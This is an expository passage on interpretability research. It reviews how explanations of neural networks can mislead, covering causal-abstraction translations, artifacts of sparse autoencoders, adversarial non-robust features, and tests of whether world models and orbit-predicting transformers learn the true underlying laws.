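Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, gave a different account of networks trained to combine rearrangements of five and six objects. A smaller group inside a larger one divides it into sets of equal size called cosets. For example, one coset contains all the rearrangements that move object 1 to position 2. If one of these is followed by a rearrangement that moves whatever is in position 2 to position 3, the combination moves object 1 to position 3. A network that detects enough facts like this can work out the answer without multiplying any matrices.

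A smaller example shows how far the two accounts can overlap. If three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every rearrangement of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle. We can write each rearrangement as a 2 × 2 matrix, and these matrices form an irreducible representation. We can also draw an arrow from the centre to each corner. When we apply a rearrangement's matrix to the arrow to corner 1, the cosine of the angle between the result and the arrow to corner 2 is 1 if the rearrangement moves corner 1 to corner 2, and −1/2 otherwise. The rearrangements that move corner 1 to corner 2 form a coset, so we have used an irreducible representation to test whether a rearrangement is in that coset.

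In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure of this kind in trained networks. The networks used sets of vectors that the matrices only exchange with one another, just as they exchange the three arrows. This partly unifies the two accounts.

They also tested explanations more strictly, by trying to turn them into proofs of the network's accuracy. We can measure accuracy on S₅ by trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs, but if we understand how the network works, we should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less calculation. Their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. With only the earlier explanations, they could not get a useful guarantee faster than by trying every pair.

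This result shows that even for a network with one hidden layer, two plausible and well-supported explanations both left out something important. They may still be correct as far as they go. The new explanation may also leave something out for the other 55 percent of networks, although a proof can also fail because its estimates are too loose.

### When the translation does the work

Most of these comparisons allowed only simple translations, such as grouping units or applying linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal abstraction rules out almost nothing if we permit any reversible translation. Under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of every network that does the task. The theorem requires that:

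- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- each layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- each layer has some activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network gives the right outputs.

Roughly, an unrestricted translation can identify the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can set the activations to values that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The translation then performs the computation that the account attributes to the network. Hudetz's worry about categories is similar, because there too a match between two structures is too easy to find.

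Sutter and colleagues showed that such translations can be found in practice. They trained reversible neural networks to serve as translations and tested them on networks that had received no training. Interchange intervention accuracy was over 80 percent on the task with two pairs of objects. On indirect object identification, it was 100 percent for untrained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

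They also followed a Pythia model with 410 million parameters through its training. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps, but a powerful translation gave nearly perfect scores from the start. The scores of linear translations rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

None of the translations could match the network trained on the pairs task to an algorithm that stores the first object, perhaps because the translations were too small. A translation that Sutter and colleagues fitted on sentences with one set of names also failed on sentences with other names.

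They conclude that if we have reason to think a network stores the relevant features linearly, we can restrict ourselves to linear translations. Otherwise we have to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do that. Sun and Toneva's measure has the same weakness, because if every mapping is allowed, every circuit implements a trivial account that leaves out the intermediate steps.

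Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but think it leaves a useful minimal notion of implementation. Even with a contrived translation, we can in principle work out how to change the network's activations to get the effects that the algorithm predicts. They argue that a good explanation should also help us predict what a network will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, we expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A translation that works only for the original shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect success with new inputs.

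Some evidence suggests that simple translations meet this standard. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear translations to locate variables in language models and predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task. In one task, a model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. Linear translations are also a sensible choice because later layers can easily read linearly stored information.

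But allowing only linear translations can be too strict. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a size. Symbols in different places were therefore nested like the layers of an onion, and a linear translation cannot separate them.

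Researchers who need a nonlinear translation can at least fit the same kind of translation to an untrained copy of the network and test both on held-out inputs. If both work equally well, the translation's success is no evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

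## Mismatches produced by the analysis tool

Interpretability researchers study networks through an instrument, often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so an unfamiliar feature may come from the SAE and not from the network. Such a feature may still appear consistently. Similarly, photographs taken towards the sun often show a row of bright discs that are not in the sky, and the same lens at the same angle produces them every time.

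### Neither noise nor a pattern in the data

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, Buckner (2020) asks whether some of the patterns that image classifiers respond to but people cannot see are artifacts, which arise when an instrument interacts with the world. Such patterns would be neither random noise, as critics claimed, nor real structure in the data, as defenders claimed.

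Artifacts can carry information. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes because of the Doppler effect, although the horn itself does not change. Forecasters use the same effect to estimate how fast a storm is approaching.

Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up waves. Suppose the signal jumps back and forth between −1 and 1. The sum of the first five waves rises to 1.18 just after each upward jump before it settles near 1. With 125 waves, the peak is 25 times closer to the jump but still reaches 1.18, and no finite number of waves removes it. The signal never exceeds 1, so the peak is misleading about the signal's height, but it locates the jump very well.

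Buckner finds "artifact" hard to define because, if it means an undesirable pattern, the same overshoot can be an artifact for one purpose and not for another. It might help a doctor pick out the phases of a heartbeat, but it could cause a serious mistake if an engineer used the peak voltage to calibrate a pacemaker.

It is simpler to define artifacts by their origin and ask separately whether they do harm. But correct readings also come from an interaction between an instrument and the world, so a practical way to tell them from artifacts is to change the instrument and keep its target the same. For example, changing a camera's lens moves or removes the discs of lens flare in a photo, but leaves the sun where it was.

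Buckner proposes sorting a network's features in three steps:

1. Separate the features that reliably predict something from those that do not. Researchers already do this by testing networks on new data.
2. Divide the predictive features into those that people can recognise and those that they cannot.
3. Divide the predictive but unrecognisable features into artifacts and patterns that are in the data but that only non-human processing can detect.

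Bird plumage shows that the second sort of pattern in step 3 exists. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in feathers that most people, with three, cannot. Buckner's example of an artifact is the faint checkerboard pattern that early image-generating networks left in their pictures. Researchers traced the checkerboards to the step size of one operation in the network and found ways to reduce them.

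### Learning from labels that look wrong

The third step is the hardest, as a dispute over one experiment shows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a target class for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. People can hardly see the alterations, so most of the new labels look wrong to them.

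Next, the researchers trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. The new network reached 63.3 percent accuracy when the target classes were random, compared with 95.3 percent for a network with normal training and the 10 percent expected from guessing.

In a harder version, the target depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled a frog. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their ears would then classify real dogs as frogs and do worse than guessing. The new network still reached 43.7 percent accuracy. It must have relied mainly on patterns that people cannot see, and these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features, because tiny changes to an image can reverse them.

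Goh suggested in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that faint traces of ordinary, visible features in the alterations might explain the result. These traces accounted for at least 23.5 percentage points of accuracy with random targets. With fixed targets, they gave only 6.81 percent accuracy, which is worse than guessing, so they don't explain the result in this harder version of the experiment.

Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training photographs it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A second network, trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled photographs, still reached 49.7 percent accuracy on the normal test. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained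 on the labelled clothing classified 91 percent of digits correctly.

Wallace concluded that the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them. Training a new network on them is an indirect form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. On this view, the new network could learn from the relabelled photographs even if they had not been altered.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the description but not the conclusion in the original team's reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. The experiment works even when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights and must be learning the features the old one used. If those features were useless on ordinary photographs, the new network would fail to classify such photographs.

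Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that fool one classifier but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time and a freshly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, while standard alterations fooled the fresh network 52.1 percent of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these alterations, the network trained on the relabelled data reached only 2.5 percent accuracy on the normal test. Labels that agree with an old network are therefore not enough to teach a new one.

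The same result shows that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to deny that such examples exist.

The reply to Wallace, that the standard alterations contain predictive information, seems right. But this completes only the first two of Buckner's steps. The Gibbs overshoot is predictive too, so we still do not know whether the features are in the photographs or arise from how this kind of network processes them.

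### The network as instrument and as target

Buckner treats the network as an instrument applied to photographs. An SAE is a second instrument, applied to the network, so an unfamiliar feature can be an artifact of the network, the SAE, or both.

Suppose an SAE applied to an image generator has a feature that activates on checkerboards. If the generator does produce checkerboards, the SAE has described it correctly, even though the checkerboards are an artifact of the generator. But an SAE might also create an artifact of its own by splitting a feature in two when neither the network nor the world contains that division. We need to vary the network or its training to find the first kind of artifact, and vary the SAE while keeping the network fixed to find the second.

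### What SAE training rewards

If *x* is a list of the network's activations, *f* is the encoder's list of feature strengths and *x̂* is the decoder's reconstruction of *x*, training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*f*)

The first term is the squared error. The second term penalises the use of many features through *S*(*f*), and the researcher chooses the penalty's weight, *λ*. A common choice for *S*(*f*) is the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 penalty, with every direction in the dictionary fixed at length 1. Neither term measures how the network uses its activations.

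The penalty distorts the SAE's output even in the simplest case. Suppose the network stores one feature with a strength of 1, the dictionary contains exactly the right direction, and *λ* is 0.1. If the SAE outputs a strength of *a*, the total loss is (1 − *a*)² + 0.1*a*, which is lowest at *a* = 0.95, so the SAE will consistently underestimate the strength by 5 percent.

The penalty can also change which features the SAE finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can learn one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine features can learn one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" feature.

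Training favours the combinations because they reduce the penalty. Suppose the network stores a blue square as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. The six-feature SAE needs two features, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. The nine-feature SAE can use a single feature along the diagonal between the two directions, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but with *λ* at 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for the separate features and 0.14 for the combination. A researcher who saw only the larger dictionary might conclude that the network has no general concept of blue, although in this example we assumed it does.

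### Larger dictionaries find different features

Leask and colleagues tested whether real SAEs converge on one set of basic features as their dictionaries grow. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Earlier work had given reason to doubt that they do. In one language model, a feature for base64 text (computer data written as ordinary characters) split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

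To test completeness, they took SAEs of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and added features from a larger one to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the feature repeats information the smaller SAE already had, and it should instead replace the most similar features there.

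Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 features. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose closest matches in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Other features in the larger SAE each resembled several in the smaller one, as a feature for "blue square" would resemble features for both "blue" and "square".

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the dictionary of the first. It had to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 directions from about four of its own 2,304. The meta-SAE broke a feature that activated on references to Albert Einstein into parts that the researchers could recognise: scientists, famous people, astronomy, things German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The parts of a rugby feature included sports,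 words that start with R, and Ireland.

Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, so the descriptions were informative as well as plausible. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variation among the original directions, so the parts omit nearly half of what distinguishes them. The parts also come from an SAE with its own dictionary size and sparsity setting, so they have no better claim to be basic than "Einstein" had. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found canonical units, and they are unsure whether any exist.

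### Changing only the starting point

An SAE starts training with random weights, which programmers control with a number called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to pair the features of the two SAEs. An algorithm matched each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this twice, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

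SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. The shared percentage fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training.

Perhaps the network has a long list of true features and each SAE finds some of them. Many of the unshared features make sense to people, which gives this idea some support. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict its activity with 86.5 percent accuracy. The feature paired with it in the other SAE activated on fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

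If every SAE drew from one fixed list, however, new SAEs should repeat more and more of the features that earlier ones had found. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model and found that about 35 percent of features still occurred in only one SAE. That share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the results best. Nine SAEs are too few to rule out a very long list, but the result is more consistent with the idea that the activations can be divided up in many ways.

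Disagreement also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with the L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90 percent of features were shared. But agreement doesn't show that the L1 features are more accurate. The principal component analysis of a quarter-cycle of the oscillator also returned the same directions every time, and those directions depended on which data the researcher had recorded.

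### Can random features pass the same tests?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily people or language models can describe its features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether an SAE could do well on such measures without finding the right features.

Researchers began by testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 together to make each activation. Some directions occurred far more often than others, as features seem to in real models. They gave four types of SAE the right dictionary size and number of active features. All four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, which would usually be considered reasonable, but three recovered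 only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. One kind had random, fixed decoder directions. Another had a random, fixed encoder, so chance determined which inputs activated each feature most strongly. In a third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The main results come from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google.

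| Measure | Normal SAE | Best handicapped SAE | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | Decoder stays near random start |
| Accuracy of predicting a feature's activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 | Decoder stays near random start |
| Accuracy of identifying a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | Decoder fixed at random |
| Success at changing one fact about a city but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 | Decoder stays near random start |

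The last test might change the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city. The third test is easier to pass than it looks, because with more than 73,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

The scores are close, but the table shows the best handicapped SAE for each measure, and no single one achieved all four scores. In the same layer of Gemma, SAEs with a completely fixed encoder or decoder rebuilt at most 61 percent of the variation and scored at most 0.64 on changing facts. Across several layers and models, normal SAEs were significantly better at rebuilding activations in all 30 comparisons, at identifying concepts in 21 of them and at changing facts in 20.

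The most successful handicap still leaves SAEs room to learn, so their high scores do not prove that random directions are enough. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction that it learned, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. A decoder direction could therefore stay within the limit and still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature that the network uses.

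The results for descriptions are more worrying. A language model could describe about 30 percent of the features with random encoders fairly well, with scores above 0.7. Finding a sensible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

### What defenders of SAEs can accept

One possible reply is that SAEs describe a network through groups of features, so we should not expect each feature to mean something alone. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by using five features at a time to identify a concept, and normal SAEs beat the best handicapped ones by only 3.0 to 7.9 percent. They also note that researchers usually label and alter features one by one, so this defence would undermine many uses of SAEs. They present their results as a criticism of current tests, not as a verdict against SAEs. If a new SAE clearly beat the handicapped versions, that would be better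 evidence that it had learned real features.

A more modest defence is that an SAE can be useful without being canonical. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for a task such as detecting a concept, removing knowledge or steering a model's output. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

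This works well when a researcher can test a feature directly. Amplifying the coffee feature in Llama 3.1 made the model choose coffee over a margarita, and that result would hold even if no other SAE contained the feature. But Paulo and Belrose also mention the hope that a full list of a model's features could help us verify that it will never lie. This approach does not work for that purpose, because a feature missing from the list could be the one that leads the model to lie.

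### Each design has a built-in geometry

Part of the disagreement between SAEs has a mathematical explanation. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analyse the region of activation space where each SAE feature is active. A feature can stand for exactly one concept only if its region matches the region where the network represents that concept. The shapes of the features' regions depend on the SAE's encoder, so choosing an encoder means assuming something about how the network arranges its concepts.

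In a standard SAE, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant and applies ReLU. A feature is active where the result is positive, which is always the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU SAEs, which set strengths below a learned threshold to zero, have regions of the same shape. Using either type therefore assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest.

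The networks that stored a symbol's place in a sequence as a size violate this assumption. Suppose a network represents first, second and third place by sizes of 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction. A ReLU feature with its boundary at 1.5 is active for second and third place. With the boundary at 2.5, it is active only for third. No boundary makes it active for second place alone, so a ReLU SAE cannot have a feature for "second", even though the network stores that information.

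TopK SAEs instead keep only the strongest features for each input, so the regions where features activate can separate concepts by angle even where a flat boundary would fail. But they keep the same number of features for every input, which builds in the assumption that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. That seems false for language models, where researchers have found truth represented along a single direction and the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

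Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real models, and each type of SAE missed concepts that did not fit its assumptions. They also designed a new type, SpaDE, which allows for curved boundaries and for concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts that the others had missed. But to choose the right SAE, we have to know something about how concepts are arranged in the network, which is part of what we wanted to learn from the SAE.

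### Separate features or one curve?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, determines where to end a line in text of a fixed width. The model must track how many characters are on the line. A sparse dictionary divided this count among a small family of features, each active over a range of counts that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges. But when the researchers averaged the model's activations for each count, the averages lay along a smooth curve in a few dimensions. They treated the features and the curve as two views of the same structure.

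*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways for a sparse dictionary to represent a curve. A fixed group of directions can span the space that contains the curve, or separate features can each mark a different part of it. Neither represents the curve as a single feature.

A circle of radius 1 shows how the dictionary's size affects what a researcher sees. Suppose the network stores a quantity as an angle on this circle, and the current value is 30 degrees. An SAE could represent the point in any of these ways:

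| Features around the circle | Strengths needed for 30 degrees | L1 total |
|---|---|---|
| 4, spaced 90 degrees apart | 0.87 at 0° and 0.50 at 90° | 1.37 |
| 8, spaced 45 degrees apart | 0.37 at 0° and 0.71 at 45° | 1.07 |
| 360, spaced 1 degree apart | 1.00 at 30° | 1.00 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct the point exactly, and the sparsity penalty favours more features. A researcher with the smallest dictionary might report that the network sorts the quantity into four categories, and one with the largest might report 360. These counts are artifacts of the dictionary, but each feature does mark a real stretch of a real circle.

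The smooth curve in the counting study also depends on a choice, because the researchers saw it only after deciding to average activations by character count. An intervention could help to show whether the model uses the whole curve or a few separate categories. If we set the activations to a point on the curve halfway between two features' peaks, a model that uses the whole curve should act as if the line had an intermediate length, while a model that uses categories should act as if the line belonged to one of the two.

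### Triangulation

Buckner recommends triangulation for neural networks. Sociologists use this practice because they often have no fully reliable method. They ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in answers that keep coming up. Similarly, a feature that appears under many training methods and settings is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, in effect ran this test on the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues had found. They made two sets of images, one with only non-robust features and one with only robust features, and trained networks on each. They used ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn from images without labels: matching altered copies of an image, filling in missing patches and removing noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could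 use what each network had learned, as a fraction of the accuracy it reached with normal images.

On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79 percent of that accuracy under every method. The non-robust features did well with labels but fell to 31 percent under the worst of the other methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not truly useful features.

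The result counts against the view that these features are simply part of the data, but it doesn't prove that they are artifacts. Li and colleagues extracted the features from networks trained with labels, so the other methods may have been at a disadvantage. A real pattern can also be visible to only one kind of observer. Birds, for example, see colours in feathers that almost no people can see.

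Agreement between tools can also mislead. Suppose two tools each produce a certain false feature 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will produce it only 1 percent of the time, so agreement is good evidence that a feature is real. If both errors come from one shared assumption, they will produce it together 10 percent of the time, and the second tool adds no evidence. Buckner also notes that until we know which settings produce which features, we don't know what to vary.

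Balagansky and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and found that many corresponded. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team behind Gemma Scope that every SAE in it had started from the same random seed. They think the match probably depends on the shared seed, which would make it much weaker evidence that the layers themselves share features.

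The analysis by Hindupur and colleagues can help in choosing which SAEs to compare. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs both assume flat boundaries, so finding a feature in both is weaker evidence for it than finding it in both a ReLU and a TopK SAE. But all three types are designed to reconstruct activations by adding up a few directions from a dictionary. If a network stores something in a way that does not fit this scheme, all three could give the same wrong result.

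## Mismatches that show the network has learned the wrong thing

If an unfamiliar pattern still appears when we analyze the network with a different tool, it probably belongs to the network, and it may be a mistake. The quantities in a physics textbook are a poor standard for judging this, because a network can store the sum and difference of position and velocity instead and still predict an oscillator perfectly. A fairer test is whether the network's quantities, whatever they are, continue to track the state of the world.

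### A test that needs no human vocabulary

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, state two conditions for a network that predicts how a system will change:

- Encoding the present state and then predicting gives the same result as waiting and then encoding what actually happened.
- States of the world that differ always get different encodings.

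In simplified notation, let *E* turn a state *s* of the world into the network's internal state, let *F* be the true law that gives the world's next state, and let *P* be the network's own prediction rule. The conditions are that *P*(*E*(*s*)) = *E*(*F*(*s*)) for every *s*, and that *E*(*s*) = *E*(*s*′) only if *s* = *s*′. Neither condition specifies which quantities the network should use.

A network that stores only the oscillator's energy meets the first condition perfectly, because energy never changes and the network can therefore predict its own internal state without error. It fails the second condition because energy alone doesn't determine the weight's position. For example, the states (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have energy 12.5 but move differently. A network that stores the sum and difference of position and velocity meets both conditions. The two states have the same sum, 7, but their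 differences are −1 and 1, so the stored values distinguish them.

The conditions need some adjustment. For example, phases that differ by a full turn must count as the same encoding. The second condition is also stricter than many tasks require. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider want one network to serve every task in its environment, but a network that only has to predict how far the weight swings can safely merge (3, 4) with (4, 3). So a network has learned the wrong thing if it merges states that its task requires it to separate, or if its predictions fail within the range of situations and interventions we want it to cover.

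### High rewards from poor predictions

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied their test to agents, programs that learn to act in an environment. Each agent had a world model that predicted the effects of its actions. The environments were simple simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a moving cart and a jointed arm. The researchers ran each world model forward without new observations and compared its predictions with encodings of what happened. A perfect match would score 100 percent.

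Some agents did well despite very poor predictions. One version of the agent TD-MPC2 received single camera images of the cart, plus the true velocities. Its prediction score had dropped to 5 percent after 30 steps, yet it earned a reward of 865. A version that received the exact state scored 83 percent and earned 878. The agents could succeed because they had other parts trained directly on reward. When the researchers removed these parts and planned with TD-MPC2's world model alone, the versions that received only images did much worse with the pendulum and the cart.

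Much of the trouble came from velocity, because a single image shows where a pole is but not which way it is swinging. States with opposite velocities, such as (3, 4) and (3, −4), therefore look the same. Even with several images, the agents encoded velocity less accurately than position. Supplying the true velocity improved the predictions of two of the three agent types, but they still did worse than agents that received the exact state.

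Ordinary probes can miss faults in a world model. In one simulation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider kept the model's encoding of the state exact and added errors only to its prediction rule. Probes still read the state perfectly, but the agent performed worse. The researchers present their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate world model, and do not claim that every world model has these faults.

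### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them.

A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The simulation followed Newton's laws but left out the small gravitational pulls between planets. The transformer's input was only a list of coordinates, each rounded to one of 7,000 values, and its task was to predict the next one. The training data contained 20 billion coordinates.

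The transformer predicted orbits very accurately. Compared with a baseline that predicts the planets stay where they are, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller at one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps ahead.

To find out what lay behind these predictions, Vafa and colleagues designed an inductive-bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some generalisations over others when it has little data. Unlike the probes that read activations, this one tests how a network learns:

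1. Choose a set of states that the network might distinguish, such as the possible positions in a board game.
2. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For example, give each state a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune (briefly retrain) a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, and record its answers for new inputs.
4. Compare the answers across datasets. Inputs in the same state should get the same answer, and inputs in different states should often get different ones.

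An oscillator network that stored only energy would always give the same output for (3, 4) and (4, 3), even when their labels differed. A network that stored the sum and difference could pass the probe, which tests only which inputs share a state.

For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answers were weighted sums of these quantities. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

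I think this result is weaker than it looks, because weighted sums are simple only in Newton's variables. A network that stored the shape of an orbit and the planet's place on it would have to learn a complicated formula from 100 examples. It could do badly even if it had lost no information, so the continuous-state version of the probe favours Newton's variables.

The experiments with force are harder to explain away. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 1 percent of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which software searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. Five samples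 of the transformer's predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not contain the distance.

The task was possible even though a planet's own mass hardly affects its path, because the fine-tuning data included two true forces from each test system. That left only the change in force with distance to work out. When Vafa and colleagues gave the true states to a very simple model that copies the answers of the most similar examples, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

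The safer conclusion from the five formulas is that no simple law fits the transformer's predictions, not that the transformer contains five laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are mostly error, the formula will change with the sample.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on the board game Othello. The networks trained only on lists of moves, and afterward the move each rated most likely was legal at least 99.2 percent of the time. But on the probe, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

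The trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the output boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right moves.

A simpler task from the same study shows why this grouping can be a mistake, since two states that allow the same next moves can differ in the moves allowed after that. In the task, a marker on a line of five positions can move left, move right or stay still. Positions 2 and 3 both allow all three moves, but a marker that starts at 3 can move left twice, while one that starts at 2 reaches the end of the line after one move.

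A transformer can still play legally because it can access the whole list of moves at every step. It can ignore a difference between two boards now and work it out later, when it affects the next move. The energy-only network cannot recover the difference later. So the probe shows that the Othello transformer does not readily build on the difference when it learns something new, which is a milder fault than losing the information. Training on Othello also helped with new tasks, such as judging whether black or white had more pieces, where the trained transformer reached 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for the untrained one.

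Vafa and colleagues point out that researchers must propose a set of states before they can use the probe. A low score is evidence against that proposal but does not show what the network uses instead.

### Fitting an ellipse or calculating a force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give the rounding of coordinates as the first reason the orbit transformer did not find Newton's law. The transformer began training with an unrelated random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 rounded values, so the lists for neighbouring values were no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. A linear probe of the lists accounted for 86 percent of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network needs accurate positions to calculate the distance that determines the force.

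Liu and colleagues instead gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the training inputs, which taught the transformers to correct mistakes instead of letting them build up. The predictions became more accurate, but the transformers still did not represent force precisely. They did so only when the researchers limited them to the last two positions.

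In Newtonian mechanics, two positions are enough to predict a planet's next position, because they give its current motion and the force depends on where it is now. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1 with speed 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. If its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), it would move in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199) without gravity. Gravity pulls it about 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

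With 100 positions, a transformer can instead fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity, with 1 as a perfect reading:

| Positions the transformer could see | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
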